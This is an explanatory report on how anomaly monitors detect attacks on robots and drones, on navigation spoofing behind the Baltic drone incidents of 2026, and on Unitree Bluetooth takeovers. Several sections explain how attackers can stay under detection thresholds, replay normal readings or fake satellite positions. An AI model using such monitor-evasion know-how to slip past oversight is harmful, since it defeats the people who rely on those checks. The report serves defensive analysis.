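|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.3 s | 1.5 m | 0.2 s |
| 4 m | 0.5 s | 2.5 m | 0.4 s |
| 10 m | 1.1 s | 5.5 m | 1.0 s |
| 20 m | 2.1 s | 10.5 m | 2.0 s |

Tall buildings might disturb the satellite readings and cause a residual of 1.5 metres for 0.6 seconds. The score would climb to 6, which would stop the robot if the threshold were 4 but not if it were 10. If the residual then dropped to 0.2 metres, the score would take two seconds to return to zero. An identical disturbance half a second after the first would raise the score to 10.5, which would stop the robot even with a threshold of 10.

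Akowuah and Kong propose a monitor that becomes more sensitive near danger. Such a monitor might use a threshold of 4 beside a school and 10 on an empty industrial estate.

### Readings that obey the physics

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012) proved in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* that no monitor relying only on a system's equations and its sensor readings can catch every attack, even with a faster computer or a better threshold. Their work covers systems that follow linear equations, like those Choi and colleagues fit, and their examples are power grids and a water network. They assume the worst possible attacker, who knows the equations and the exact state of the system at all times.

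An attack is undetectable exactly when two starting states x₁ and x₂ exist such that

y(x₁, attack, t) = y(x₂, no attack, t) at every time t

The readings under attack match those that an unattacked system would produce from a different starting point. A monitor that raised an alarm at these readings would therefore also raise one for the unattacked system.

For example, a robot on a straight track starts at 0 metres and moves at 1 metre a second, but its position sensor always reads 2 metres too high. The readings are 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres when the true positions are 0, 1, 2 and 3. A healthy robot that started at 2 metres would give the same readings. The reading increases by 1 metre each second, as expected from the commands, so the residual is zero.

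The residual depends on when the error begins. If the offset appeared while the robot was moving, the reading would jump by 3 metres in one second instead of 1 metre, and the residual would be 2 metres. An offset present from the start causes no such jump.

A landmark can expose false position readings because it gives the monitor a separate check on where the robot is. If a charging post stands at 10 metres and the robot's camera shows the post directly alongside, the robot must be at 10 metres. If its position sensor reads 12, the monitor has a residual of 2 metres. But the robot takes ten seconds to reach the post, and if there is a staircase at 8 metres, the robot gets there two seconds before the monitor can detect the error. A faster monitor would not help here, because the detection delay depends on the distance to the next landmark.

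A monitor can detect an attack sooner if it has reliable information about the robot's starting state. *Dynamic Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems with Side Initial State Information* (Chen, Kar and Moura, 2015) analyses monitors that have some tamper-proof information about this state. For example, if the operator is certain that the robot set off from a dock at 0 metres, a first reading of 2 metres is wrong.

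Partial knowledge of a robot's starting state helps a monitor detect an attack only if it rules out the false starting state implied by the readings. Chen and colleagues describe a remotely controlled vehicle that is known to be stationary at the start, but whose position is unknown. A monitor could use this knowledge to detect readings that imply the vehicle was already moving, but not readings that shift its position by a constant amount. In some systems, an attack can change the motion without changing any of the readings, and even complete knowledge of the starting state doesn't expose it. Other attacks become detectable only as more readings arrive, which may be too late to prevent harm.

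A monitor can also add a secret test signal to the commands, such as a slight swerve, and check that the sensor readings respond. This can expose an attacker who plays back old sensor recordings. But Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that, against the worst-case attacker, a test signal does not change which attacks are undetectable. Choi and colleagues propose a different test, in which the vehicle briefly switches to other controller settings and makes a few manoeuvres. The proof does not cover this test because switching settings changes the system's equations. Choi and colleagues did not try the test out.

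Real sensors are noisy, so a practical monitor needs an alarm threshold, and attackers can design attacks that stay below it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out an attacker who closely imitates their vehicle's normal behaviour. They consider this difficult for someone who has to act on the sensors from outside and does not know the vehicle's physical properties, controller settings or planned movements. The theorem assumes the attacker has all of that information, so it shows what is possible, but not how often anyone could do it.

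### Using several sensors

Vehicles often combine sensors to estimate their position. A car may use satellite signals, inertial sensors and lidar scans compared with a map. If only the satellite position is false, it will not match the other two estimates.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences for self-driving cars, ground robots and drones. They group the defences into seven families, including hardened sensors, sensor fusion, checks on control software and comparisons between vehicles. Checks on the planner and controller work on many kinds of vehicle, but the researchers conclude that these checks are most effective against large or persistent deviations. This fits how the cumulative sum works, since a large residual brings the sum to the threshold quickly and a moderate one does so only if it lasts.

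The review also found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against a vehicle that combined data from several sensors. Many published attacks may therefore work less well on real vehicles than in the papers. The protection from sensor fusion is just as poorly measured, and some attacks have corrupted the combined result.

Attacks often have to last for some time to cause harm, and each additional camera frame gives a monitor another chance to find a contradiction. Tracking software tends to ignore an object that appears in a single frame, so an attacker may have to keep a false object in place over many frames. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which sustaining a false prediction for six frames was much harder than creating it for one.

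But a small error in estimated position can have serious effects on the software that uses the estimate. In a demonstration on recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues shifted a car's estimated position by less than a metre. This caused the prediction software to forecast, wrongly, that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car. An error that a position monitor would classify as minor might be enough to make a planner brake or swerve.

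### Cameras that watch factory arms

A factory arm repeats the same movements, so its normal motion is much easier to describe than a delivery robot's. But the angle sensors in its joints usually report through the same controller that moves the arm. An intruder in that controller can change the arm's path while sending operators recordings from a normal cycle. The Stuxnet malware did this to industrial equipment, altering commands while replaying normal readings to operators. If a monitor relied on those readings, they would match its physics model and it would miss the change.

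*ViSTR-GP* (Aftabi, Samaha and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds an overhead camera that the controller cannot influence. Software separates the arm from the background in each video frame, and a fitted model converts the arm's outline into joint angles. The residual is the difference between these angles and the ones the arm reports. A statistical model trained only on normal cycles describes how large the residual usually is at each point in the task and how errors in different joints are correlated. The monitor raises an alarm if a frame's residual is too unlikely under this model.

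The test used a small assembly line at the University of South Carolina, where an arm put together and took apart a four-part model rocket. The researchers recorded ten normal cycles of about 21 seconds each. They then altered the task so that the gripper ended up 5, 1, 0.5 or 0.2 centimetres too low, and repeated each version three times. The monitor received joint angles from a normal cycle while the camera filmed the altered one. A person watching can't see the smallest change, but it equals the 2-millimetre tolerance of the rocket parts, so it could plausibly spoil the product.

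The method detected the attacks earlier and raised alarms more often than three simplified versions of itself, and its advantage was clearest in the subtlest attacks. However, the researchers set the threshold so that 0.5% of normal frames would cause an alarm. At 30 frames a second, that is 540 false alarms an hour for a single arm, or about three in every cycle. A factory could not stop the line for each one, so it would have to wait for several suspicious frames close together, for instance by keeping a cumulative sum of the residuals, and detection would take longer.

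A delay of a few seconds may not matter if the result is a defective part, because staff can remove the part before it leaves the factory, but the delay could be too long if the arm is about to hit a worker. The experiment measured small changes in an assembly task and does not show how well the method would protect people nearby.

### Learned models of normal motion

Some machines are too complicated for simple equations, or their operators do not know the weights and motor strengths the equations require. A monitor can instead use a world model, a program that learns from examples to predict what happens next, given the current situation and an action. In *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026) used one to monitor a robotic crane at Imperial College London through cameras alone.

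Their system has two parts. The first infers hidden properties, such as the strength of each motor, from the crane's recent movements. The second combines this estimate with the operator's current command to predict the crane's next position. The monitor can raise an alarm if the inferred properties change, which suggests a failing motor, or if the prediction is wrong, which might mean that the load has hit something. The researchers trained both parts in simulation, where they varied the motor strengths at random, so they did not need recordings of real accidents.

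The tests of the monitor covered 240 runs with five human operators. Nothing went wrong in 80 runs, something struck the load or its cable in 40, and one of the three motors ran at 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of its normal speed in the other 120. The scores below are average precision, which measures how reliable the alarms are across all possible thresholds. A perfect monitor scores 1, and random alarms scored 0.17.

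| Monitor | Accurate motion capture | Ordinary cameras only |
|---|---|---|
| Physics simulator tuned to the crane | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Best earlier learned method | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| AWARE | 0.93 | 0.77 |

AWARE was only slightly better than the earlier method when measurements were accurate. Its advantage was much larger with noisy camera data, mainly because noise degraded the estimate of hidden properties less than it degraded the prediction of the next position. AWARE also identified the faulty motor from camera data in 88% of cases.

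A general model that looked for collisions in the video scored only 0.37. Beddow and colleagues attribute such results to poor modeling of how motion develops over time. A weakening motor, for example, hardly changes how the crane looks in any single image.

The results are less informative about speed, because a run counted as a success if the alarm came at any point during the fault. The estimate of motor strength took about 80 readings to settle after the fault began, or four seconds at 20 readings a second. A swinging load could hit someone in that time, although the alarm may come before the estimate settles.

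Cameras could let outsiders help monitor robots. A port authority, for example, could watch a crane without access to its software, and the crane's owner could not switch the monitor off. But the monitor also needs a record of what the operator ordered. In the experiment, two of the four cameras followed the operator's hands. An autonomous robot has no operator to film, so an outside monitor would need a trustworthy copy of the robot's commands.

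The learned model also shares a weakness with the fitted equations, because both use normal operation under the recorded conditions as their baseline. For example, Beddow and colleagues expect false alarms if a mobile robot moves to different terrain. They tested a single crane and left out runs in which the cameras lost track of the load, so a working installation would probably perform less well.

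### Normal motion towards a wrong goal

None of these monitors checks whether the robot's orders are legitimate. In the system that Choi and colleagues built, the navigation software calculates a target and the model predicts how the vehicle will respond to it. If someone changes the destination, both the target and the prediction change. The vehicle then turns as predicted, so the residual stays small even though the vehicle is going to the wrong place.

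The same is true when the planner reacts to false sensor data. If an attacker makes a car's lidar register an obstacle that does not exist, the planner orders hard braking and the car brakes as a car of its weight should. Choi and colleagues exclude attacks on systems such as computer vision from their study. A monitor like theirs would have no large residual to detect here, because the interference happens before the stage that its model covers. Likewise, if a crane operator deliberately swung a load towards a worker, AWARE would raise no alarm until the load hit something, because the crane would be obeying its commands.

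The camera above the factory arm has a similar limit. It detects only a difference between the path the arm reports and the path it takes, so it would miss an intruder who changed the path but left the joint readings alone. Comparing the arm's movement with its original program would still expose the change, but a delivery robot has no scripted path to compare against.

A robot's motion can occasionally give a hint about its new purpose. Extra equipment makes a drone heavier, so it responds more slowly than its model predicts. But a parcel has the same effect, so the discrepancy does not show what the added weight is.

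A delivery robot driving to a motorway at its usual speed would produce residuals as small as those of one driving to a customer. To tell the two apart, a monitor also has to check the robot's plan and compare its destination with one that somebody authorised.

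## Ukrainian strike drones that strayed into the Baltic states in 2026

In 2026, dozens of Ukrainian attack drones bound for Russia strayed over Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland. Unlike the civilian drones that some owners arm, these were built as weapons, so only their destination changed. A residual test might detect nothing unusual, because a drone with a false satellite position can still respond correctly to every command.

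### What happened

On the night of 25 March, Ukraine was attacking Ust-Luga, a Russian port on the Baltic Sea. At about 2:30, a drone that had entered Latvia from Russia exploded in the Krāslava region. Military Times, citing a senior Latvian officer, reported that radar had detected the drone about ten minutes earlier. At 3:43, another drone crossed into north-eastern Estonia and hit the chimney of the Auvere power station. Nobody was injured, and the plant's output did not change.

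On 7 May, two drones hit an oil depot in Rēzekne, 40 kilometres inside Latvia, and damaged four empty tanks (Höller, 2026, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*). Latvia's defence minister resigned three days later. On 19 May, a Romanian F-16 on a NATO patrol shot down a drone over southern Estonia. *Romanian F-16 shoots down drone in Estonia during NATO air policing mission* (Marica, 2026) calls this a first for the Romanian detachment.

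More incidents followed in summer and autumn. The table gives the time of the first public alert in each case, where there was one.

| Date and place | First public alert | What the drone did |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March, Krāslava, Latvia | None | Exploded at about 2:30 |
| 25 March, Auvere, Estonia | About 8:30, for a later threat | Hit a chimney at 3:43 |
| 7 May, Rēzekne, Latvia | After the explosion | Two drones hit an oil depot |
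| 19 May, southern Estonia | 12:00 | Fell in a marsh after a Romanian jet fired on it |
| 8 June, eastern Latvia | 9:18 | Fell after French jets fired on it |
| 14 August, eastern Latvia | Shortly before 4:00 | Fell after NATO jets fired on it |
| 11 November, Latvia | About 2:30 | Flew in from Lithuania, crossed the country and left for Estonia |

The June times come from Lrytas' *Latvijoje paskelbus oro pavojų* (2026), and the August times from Gulf News' *NATO jets shoot down drone over eastern Latvian airspace*. On 27 November, another drone briefly entered Latvia, according to Reuters' *Drone briefly violates Latvian airspace, Latvian armed forces say* (2026).

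Estonia has published the most complete count. Its defence minister, Martin Herem, said that 39 Ukrainian drones had entered the country on 12 days and that six had come down there, including the one the F-16 hit. *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (2026), from the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, lists three occasions without an alert. On 27 March and 18 July, the air force judged from the drones' direction that none was necessary. On 24 August, people found wreckage near Aakre, and the air force still does not know when that drone arrived.

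The figure of three makes the warnings look better than they were. It leaves out 25 March, presumably because Estonia sent an alert that day, but the alert came almost five hours after the drone hit the chimney.

Four more drones, all carrying explosives, crashed in Finland in March and April without hurting anyone. Finnish authorities concluded in September that strong jamming and the weather had pushed them off course, as Lehto (2026) reported in *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace*.

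### How jamming and spoofing mislead a receiver

A satellite-navigation receiver works out its position from the time signals take to arrive from at least four satellites. The signals travel at the speed of light, so a timing error of one microsecond adds 300 metres to a measured distance. They are faint by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can easily overpower them.

Jamming covers the real signals with noise, so the receiver has no reliable position and the drone has to continue by other means. If it holds its compass heading and its speed through the air, the wind can carry it off course without anyone steering it. A crosswind of 10 metres a second would move it 3 kilometres sideways in five minutes, the distance from the Russian border to Auvere, and 18 kilometres in half an hour.

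Spoofing replaces the real signals with false ones. If a drone is flying north along its planned route and its receiver starts to report a position 20 kilometres too far east, the software turns the drone west to correct the apparent error. The drone ends up 20 kilometres west of its route, while its receiver reports that it is on the route.

Ramsey Faragher, head of the Royal Institute of Navigation in London, told the Telegraph that Russia does something similar. According to a summary of the article by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, he says that false signals make the drones register as much deeper inside Russia than they are, so they drift west towards NATO countries. Jamming often comes first, because a receiver that has lost the real satellites searches for new signals and may lock on to the false ones. Faragher also describes signals that give the wrong date, sometimes by decades,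 to disable the drone by crashing its software rather than to redirect it.

### What a drone could check for itself

Software can check the satellite position against the inertial sensors the drone already carries. It adds up the drone's movements since take-off to estimate the drone's location without using any radio signal. If the satellite position jumps by 5 kilometres in a second, the software can reject it, since no propeller-driven drone flies that fast.

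Choi and colleagues' monitor caught spoofing quickly on a small rover, but a flight from Ukraine to the Baltic coast takes hours, and inertial errors grow with time. A constant error of *b* in measured acceleration produces this error in position after *t* seconds:

position error = ½ × b × t²

An accelerometer error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, makes the position estimate wrong by 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. Better sensors drift more slowly but cost more. After ten minutes of jamming, a drone with this error would have to accept any satellite position within 1.8 kilometres of its own estimate, because it could not determine which was wrong. After 13 minutes, the margin would exceed 3 kilometres, the distance between Auvere and the border. Jamming therefore hides later spoofing from an inertial check, even if nobody planned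 the two together.

Comparing the ground with a stored map avoids this build-up of errors. A camera photographs the landscape, or an altimeter measures its rises and dips, and software finds the best fit on the map. Each match gives a new position that does not depend on the previous one. However, the method needs distinctive ground, and many of the stray drones flew over the Gulf of Finland or Lake Peipus, where open water offers very little to match. Cloud and fresh snow also make matching harder for cameras.

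According to UNIAN, Ukraine uses drones that navigate by camera and terrain matching and can hit targets almost 500 kilometres from their operators. Some targets near the Baltic are much farther away, up to 1,000 kilometres from Ukrainian territory by Military Times' estimate. The UNIAN summary gives no success rate for the cameras, so it is hard to judge how much protection they provide on such flights. It is also unclear whether the drones that strayed carried such cameras.

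A camera may even have contributed to the damage in Rēzekne. Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian armed forces' drone competence centre, noted that both drones had hit the same oil depot and suggested that an AI component in their guidance might be the reason, according to BB.LV's *Why Ukrainian Drones Attacked the Oil Depot in Rezekne* (2026). The tanks may have looked like the Russian ones the drones were meant to attack. This is only a theory, but it shows that recognising a type of target is different from knowing where it is. A drone that checked its location against a map before attacking could have detected that it was in the wrong country.

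An antenna array can also help detect false signals by measuring the direction they come from. Real signals arrive from satellites spread across the sky, while those from a single false transmitter all come from the same direction, often from near the horizon. The array can also reduce its sensitivity towards the transmitter and increase it towards the satellites, which helps against jamming as well. Faragher considers such steerable antennas the long-term solution but says they are still very expensive. A drone meant to explode on arrival has to be cheap, and money spent on extra components can't be spent on more drones. Faragher also mentions evidence that Russia has tested jamming and spoofing from satellites, and false signals from orbit would no longer come from the horizon.

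A receiver can also check who produced a signal. Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, has offered this to civilian users since July 2025 through OSNMA (Open Service Navigation Message Authentication). Each satellite sends its navigation data with a short code computed using a secret key, then publishes the key about half a minute later. The receiver repeats the computation and checks that the codes match. A forger can't compute the right code before the key is published, so invented data fails the check.

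The delay of half a minute is tolerable for a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour, which covers 1.5 kilometres in that time. A more serious weakness is that the receiver needs a roughly correct clock of its own. If false signals set that clock to an earlier date, a forger can reuse keys that the satellites have already published. OSNMA also checks the data but not the path the signal took. If someone rebroadcasts real Galileo signals, their codes are still valid, and a receiver that accepts them computes the position of the antenna that first picked them up. Jamming also defeats OSNMA, because it leaves the receiver no signal to authenticate.

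These checks can't return a drone to its route unless it has another way to navigate. A civilian drone that detects spoofing can land, but an armed drone over a foreign country has no obvious safe option. If it crashes, it leaves explosives on the ground. In June, a farmer mowing in south-eastern Estonia found a wreck containing about 5 kilograms of explosive, as Tricarico (2026) reported in *Drohnenangriffe in baltischen Staaten*.

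### Seeing a small drone from outside

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, while the Earth's surface curves away beneath them. Over flat ground, the maximum distance in kilometres at which a radar can detect an object is roughly

d = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ is the height of the antenna and h₂ the height of the object, both in metres. For an antenna 25 metres above the ground and a drone flying straight towards it at 180 kilometres an hour, the results are:

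| Drone's height | Maximum distance | Time until it reaches the radar |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 41 km | 14 minutes |
| 100 m | 62 km | 21 minutes |
| 400 m | 103 km | 34 minutes |

Forests and hills shorten these distances, sometimes drastically. A small drone also reflects little of the radar's energy, and it can fly so slowly that the filters that remove birds and cars from the display remove it too. Herem says that Estonian radars detect objects flying below 100 metres only intermittently. Estonia is buying more radars, as well as acoustic sensors that pick up engine noise. Herem thinks that such additions already give Latvia a slightly better picture of its airspace.

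Even perfect radar would not show where a drone was meant to go. On the night of 1 September, Estonia's air force watched about ten drones moving along the Russian side of the border. At around 3:00, one turned towards the Estonian city of Narva, and the authorities alerted the public, but it turned back without entering the country. Half an hour later, another crossed the border in the south-east. The air force commander, Riivo Valge, called its behaviour unpredictable, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia issues alerts after drones approach and cross border* (2026).

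A turn is weak evidence of a diversion because, as Herem explains, planners route drones around hills and air defences. A drone that is about to stray can look like one following its plan, at least until it heads for the border. The diversion may have begun an hour before that, hundreds of kilometres away. Observers in Estonia can measure the time from the border to impact, but this is only the last part of the time between diversion and harm. Observers who can see the drone do not know its planned route, so they cannot tell when it has left it, and neither can its operator if the drone sends nothing back.

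The interception on 19 May went well because the defenders had several sources of evidence. Latvia warned Estonia that a drone was on its way, and Estonian radar then detected it too (Bir, 2026, *Suspected Ukrainian drone shot down by NATO jet over Estonia*). Romania's defence ministry says its jets took off at about 11:03. If that is local time, they had almost an hour before the drone entered Estonia at around noon. The weather was good enough for the pilots to identify the drone by eye before firing, according to Gândul's *Un F-16 românesc a doborât o dronă ucraineană deasupra Estoniei*.

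These conditions are uncommon. According to *Unmanned aerial vehicles from russia enter Latvian airspace*, the Latvian Ministry of Defence's account of 7 May, NATO jets may engage a target only after visual identification, and only when firing would not endanger civilians. Estonian forces also avoid firing towards Russia. Herem estimates that keeping ground-based air defences ready around the clock would take more than 1,000 people all year.

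The flight of 11 November shows that, under those rules, even good detection may not be enough to stop a drone. A drone entered Latvia from Lithuania at about 2:30 and crossed the country from south to north. NATO jets had already responded in Lithuania and continued over Latvia, but never had suitable conditions to shoot it down. Latvia's interceptor drones were all stationed near the eastern border. The drone flew on towards Estonia, where sensors lost it, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Naktī uz 11. novembri Latvijas gaisa telpā ielidojuši trīs bezpilota lidaparāti*.

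### Public alerts

If nobody can stop the drone, the most useful response is to get people indoors. Latvia's emergency services advise sheltering behind at least two walls, which takes a minute or two for someone already at home. A warning can therefore be useful even if it comes only a few minutes before the drone.

On 25 March, neither Estonia nor Latvia issued an alert in time. The Estonian General Staff says in ERR's *Defense Forces* that only a few minutes passed between the border crossing and the impact at Auvere, too few to activate an alert. Latvia had about ten minutes, but its officers were still working out where the drone was heading when it exploded. In BB.LV's *Угроза беспилотника* (2026), Latvia's military commander, Kaspars Pudāns, admits that some sensors had not supplied the information needed for a faster assessment. Latvia's armed forces then decided against an alert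 because the danger had passed.

Estonia sent its first alert that day at about 8:30, when more drones seemed likely to cross the border. The armed forces had meant it for two north-eastern counties, but the app notification went to the whole country and did not specify an area. Some people received alerts in a mixture of Russian and Estonian. So many people called the emergency number that it was overloaded for about ten minutes, and some callers with real emergencies had to wait. The text messages went only to the intended counties, according to ERR's *Threat notifications like Wednesday's mean people must be ready to seek shelter*.

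The failure in Rēzekne is harder to excuse, because the drones were detected early enough to meet the timing condition but the response was too slow. At 180 kilometres an hour, a drone needs about 13 minutes to fly the 40 kilometres from the border, and the armed forces had identified the drones on radar. Residents of two other districts received alerts first. Accounts differ on how late the Rēzekne alert was. Meduza's *Ukrainian drones crashing in Latvia trigger a government crisis* (2026) cites local reports that it came when people could already see and hear the drones. Residents told Latvian Television that they had heard a drone about an hour before the warning, according to a briefing from the EPP Group, a political group in the European Parliament. A defence ministry representative acknowledged in BB.LV's *Why Latvia Has Not Shot Down a Single Drone Yet* (2026) that people got the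 message only after the explosion.

An army inquiry later found shortcomings but led to no disciplinary penalties. Its report is classified (nra.lv, *Dronu incidents Rēzeknē; atklāta jauna informācija, ko nedrīkst publicēt*, 2026), so outsiders cannot tell which step took so long.

In March, the Estonian General Staff rejected sending automatic alerts while drones are still over Russia. Ukraine attacks targets near the border so often that residents would get many needless warnings and might start to ignore them. After the Rēzekne incident, the Latvian ministry took the opposite view, saying that waiting for a drone to cross the border could be too late. Estonia's alert for Narva on 1 September suggests that it has since moved towards earlier alerts, though an officer still decides whether to send them.

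Alerting people earlier produces more false alarms. Fakti.bg's *Over 12 days* (2026) reports that Latvia issued nine air alerts in May, some of them for drones that nobody confirmed. Latvia limits the disruption by using two alert levels. Yellow means that a threat is possible and people need only stay informed, while orange means that the armed forces have detected a threat and people must follow instructions at once. Daily Baltic's *Latvia warns of airspace threat in Balvi as Ludza alert ends* (2026) describes a yellow alert in one district on the night of 27 November, just as the threat in another was ending.

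On 11 November, Latvia used both levels to follow the drone across the country, raising the alert in each district as the drone approached and cancelling it once the drone had gone. Most people therefore got a warning only when they needed one. Lithuania's alerts that night included one for Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*).

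In Estonia, some people have missed text alerts because of poor coverage or spam filters. The country expects to have cell broadcast, which reaches every phone in an area within seconds, by spring 2027, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia to test nationwide EE-ALARM warning system on Wednesday* (2026). Latvia already had cell broadcast in May, but it did not help Rēzekne because nobody sent the message in time.

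### Why the drones strayed

Officials agree that most of the drones were Ukrainian, but disagree about why they strayed. On 10 May, Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that Russian electronic warfare was deliberately diverting them from their targets. Höller considers this the strongest public confirmation so far that Russia uses the tactic. But Sybiha's government launched the drones and has an obvious interest in blaming Russia for damage to an ally.

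Russia has a plausible motive for sending drones into NATO countries. Mārtiņš Vargulis, a former senior official in Latvia's defence ministry, told The Times that a few drones let Russia test those countries' defences and create political tension at very little cost. UNIAN, which summarises the argument, points out that the May incident helped bring down Latvia's coalition government. But Russia could benefit from that outcome without having planned it.

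Western officials quoted after the March incidents called them accidents. Ralf Ziebold of the German Aerospace Center told Defense News that the interference is meant to protect targets from drones that navigate by satellite. A transmitter defending the port of Ust-Luga would do this by pushing drones away, and Estonia is less than 50 kilometres from the port. Finland's findings also fit an accident better than deliberate steering, since jamming and wind can explain the four crashes there.

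Herem adds causes that may not involve Russian signals, such as a mistake in the drone's settings, a technical fault or damage from Russian air defences. Even a one-degree error in heading, if never corrected, puts a drone about 17 kilometres off course after 1,000 kilometres.

Russian media have claimed that the Baltic states opened their airspace to Ukrainian attacks, which all three deny. Herem argues that thousands of drones have attacked Russian targets near Estonia and only 39 have entered the country, most of them for a few minutes. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, less than 2% entered Estonia. Even if radars missed some drones, this is good evidence against a regular route through the country. It is much weaker evidence about Russia's intentions, because a small share would be expected if the drones strayed by accident, but also if Russia rarely tried to redirect them or usually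 failed.

Investigators might hope to settle the matter from the wreckage. What they could find depends on the cause:

| Possible cause | What the wreckage might contain | What else investigators would need |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong route settings | The stored route, if the memory survived | The route that Ukraine meant to enter |
| Jamming | A record of lost satellite signals | Radio measurements and weather data |
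| Spoofing | A record of false positions that look normal | A radar track showing where the drone really was |
| Damage from air defences | Broken parts, which are hard to tell from crash damage | Tracking data from before the crash |

The explosion may destroy the drone's memory, and a cheap drone may not keep a log at all. Herem says the surviving parts found in Estonia could not disprove Ukraine's statement that it does not plan routes through the country. The Finnish investigators had four drones of the same type. They combined technical examinations with monitoring data and information from other countries, including Ukraine, according to Știrile ProTV's *Finlanda confirmă*. Their investigation took more than five months.

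Proof of spoofing would not establish intent. Comparing the drone's log with a radar track could show that its receiver had miscalculated its position by 20 kilometres, but the spoofing operator could have wanted the drone either to miss a port or to reach Latvia. To determine which, investigators would need the spoofing operator's orders, or a pattern across many flights that protecting Russian targets could not explain.

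People on the ground can take shelter without knowing why a drone strayed. Sensors followed the drone of 11 November across Latvia and into Estonia, and officers warned one district after another, yet Herem says nobody can give a substantiated explanation of why it left its course. The cause matters more for preventing the next incident. Ukraine could catch a wrong route setting before take-off by comparing each planned route with a map of its neighbours' borders. That check would not stop a drone with a correct route from straying if it lost its satellite signals near Ust-Luga in a strong east wind.

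## Bluetooth takeovers of Unitree robots in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have twice shown that a stranger within Bluetooth range of a Unitree robot could take over its software. A drone that strays because of jamming, by contrast, may run its own software correctly until it crashes. Unitree is a Chinese company that makes four-legged and humanoid robots and has pledged not to arm them. The first set of flaws, UniPwn, became public in September 2025, and the second, UniBLEed, in August 2026.

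### UniPwn

Unitree's robots use Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio link, so that a new owner can connect them to Wi-Fi from a phone. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found that a stranger could use this link to gain root access, the highest level of permission on a computer. All the robots used the same built-in encryption keys, and the set-up program did not check the data it received. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, this access gave an attacker complete control of a robot. To the magazine's knowledge, this was the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid.

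The affected models were the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. They share firmware, the software built into a device, according to *CVE-2025-35027* in the United States' National Vulnerability Database. A single flaw therefore affected all four. The Nottinghamshire police in England had begun testing a Go2, and Makris says he tried to warn them before publishing but got no answer.

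Makris and Finisterre called the flaw "wormable", meaning that an infected robot could scan for other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range and infect them without anyone's help. Their claim follows from the flaw, because an infected robot has a Bluetooth radio and the other robots all accept the same keys. But their published proof of concept only reboots a robot, and IEEE Spectrum doesn't report any test of whether an infection spreads between robots.

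The researchers first contacted Unitree in May 2025, and the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them "in the near future". New legal duties in Europe are meant to make it harder for manufacturers to stop replying to researchers.

Later evidence on those fixes is mixed. By 2026, an attacker needed each G1's own key, which suggests that Unitree had stopped using one key for every robot, at least on that model. But *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) covers an investigation by Benn Jordan that included running arbitrary commands on a Unitree robot dog through the Wi-Fi password. That robot may have had old firmware, but an owner still could not safely assume in May 2026 that the problem had been fixed.

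### UniBLEed

Olivier Laflamme, a security researcher, spent about three months examining the G1 EDU, the version of the humanoid sold for research and teaching. He found two ways to get root access to its main computer, one that works from the robot's own network and one that starts over Bluetooth. This computer runs the motors, camera and speakers, so whoever controls it effectively controls the robot. Xakep's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) reports that he reproduced the flaws on four robots and that the flaws affect firmware versions 1.4.5 to 1.5.2.

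INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, lists both flaws as high severity. The Bluetooth flaw scores 7.7 out of 10 in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), and the network flaw scores 8.7 in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026).

The Bluetooth takeover depended on a flaw in Unitree's cloud service, which would release a robot's secret key to anyone with a Unitree account without checking whether the account owned that robot. An infected G1 could then attack another G1 in range. Laflamme tested this on two robots in one room, which shows that the infection can spread but provides little evidence about how it would spread in a warehouse with dozens of robots.

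If an infected robot took two minutes to take over one neighbour, and each newly infected robot did the same, the number of infected robots would double every two minutes and could reach 32 in ten minutes. A person who spent fifteen minutes investigating the first alarm would be too late to protect the rest.

Unitree responded faster than in 2025. It added the missing ownership check in July 2026, about two months after Laflamme's report and before he published on 27 August. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), the check blocks the exact procedure he used to spread the attack. An attacker now needs an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier.

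The firmware took longer, and on 28 August The Hacker News could not confirm that any released version contained the fixes. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it blocks the attack, although Laflamme has not checked this. Owners have to install the update, and a G1 with old firmware remains exposed to anyone who collected its key before July.

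### Data the G1 sent without telling its operator

Even without an intruder, the G1 sent out reports its operators had not asked for. Makris and Finisterre audited the robot with Alias Robotics, a Spanish robot security company. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that it connected to two outside servers within five seconds of starting and sent them a report every 300 seconds without notifying the operator.

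On 9 September 2025, the researchers captured ten minutes of these reports inside the robot, before they were encrypted. Each was about 4.5 kilobytes and contained the battery's state, the robot's orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, and a list of active services.

The robot may also have sent sound or pictures, but this is less certain. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), the full report on the audit, includes audio and visual data in its summary of what left the robot. The shorter paper describes microphones that record continuously and software that can stream video to the cloud, but says the limited inspection could not confirm that the robot sent such data.

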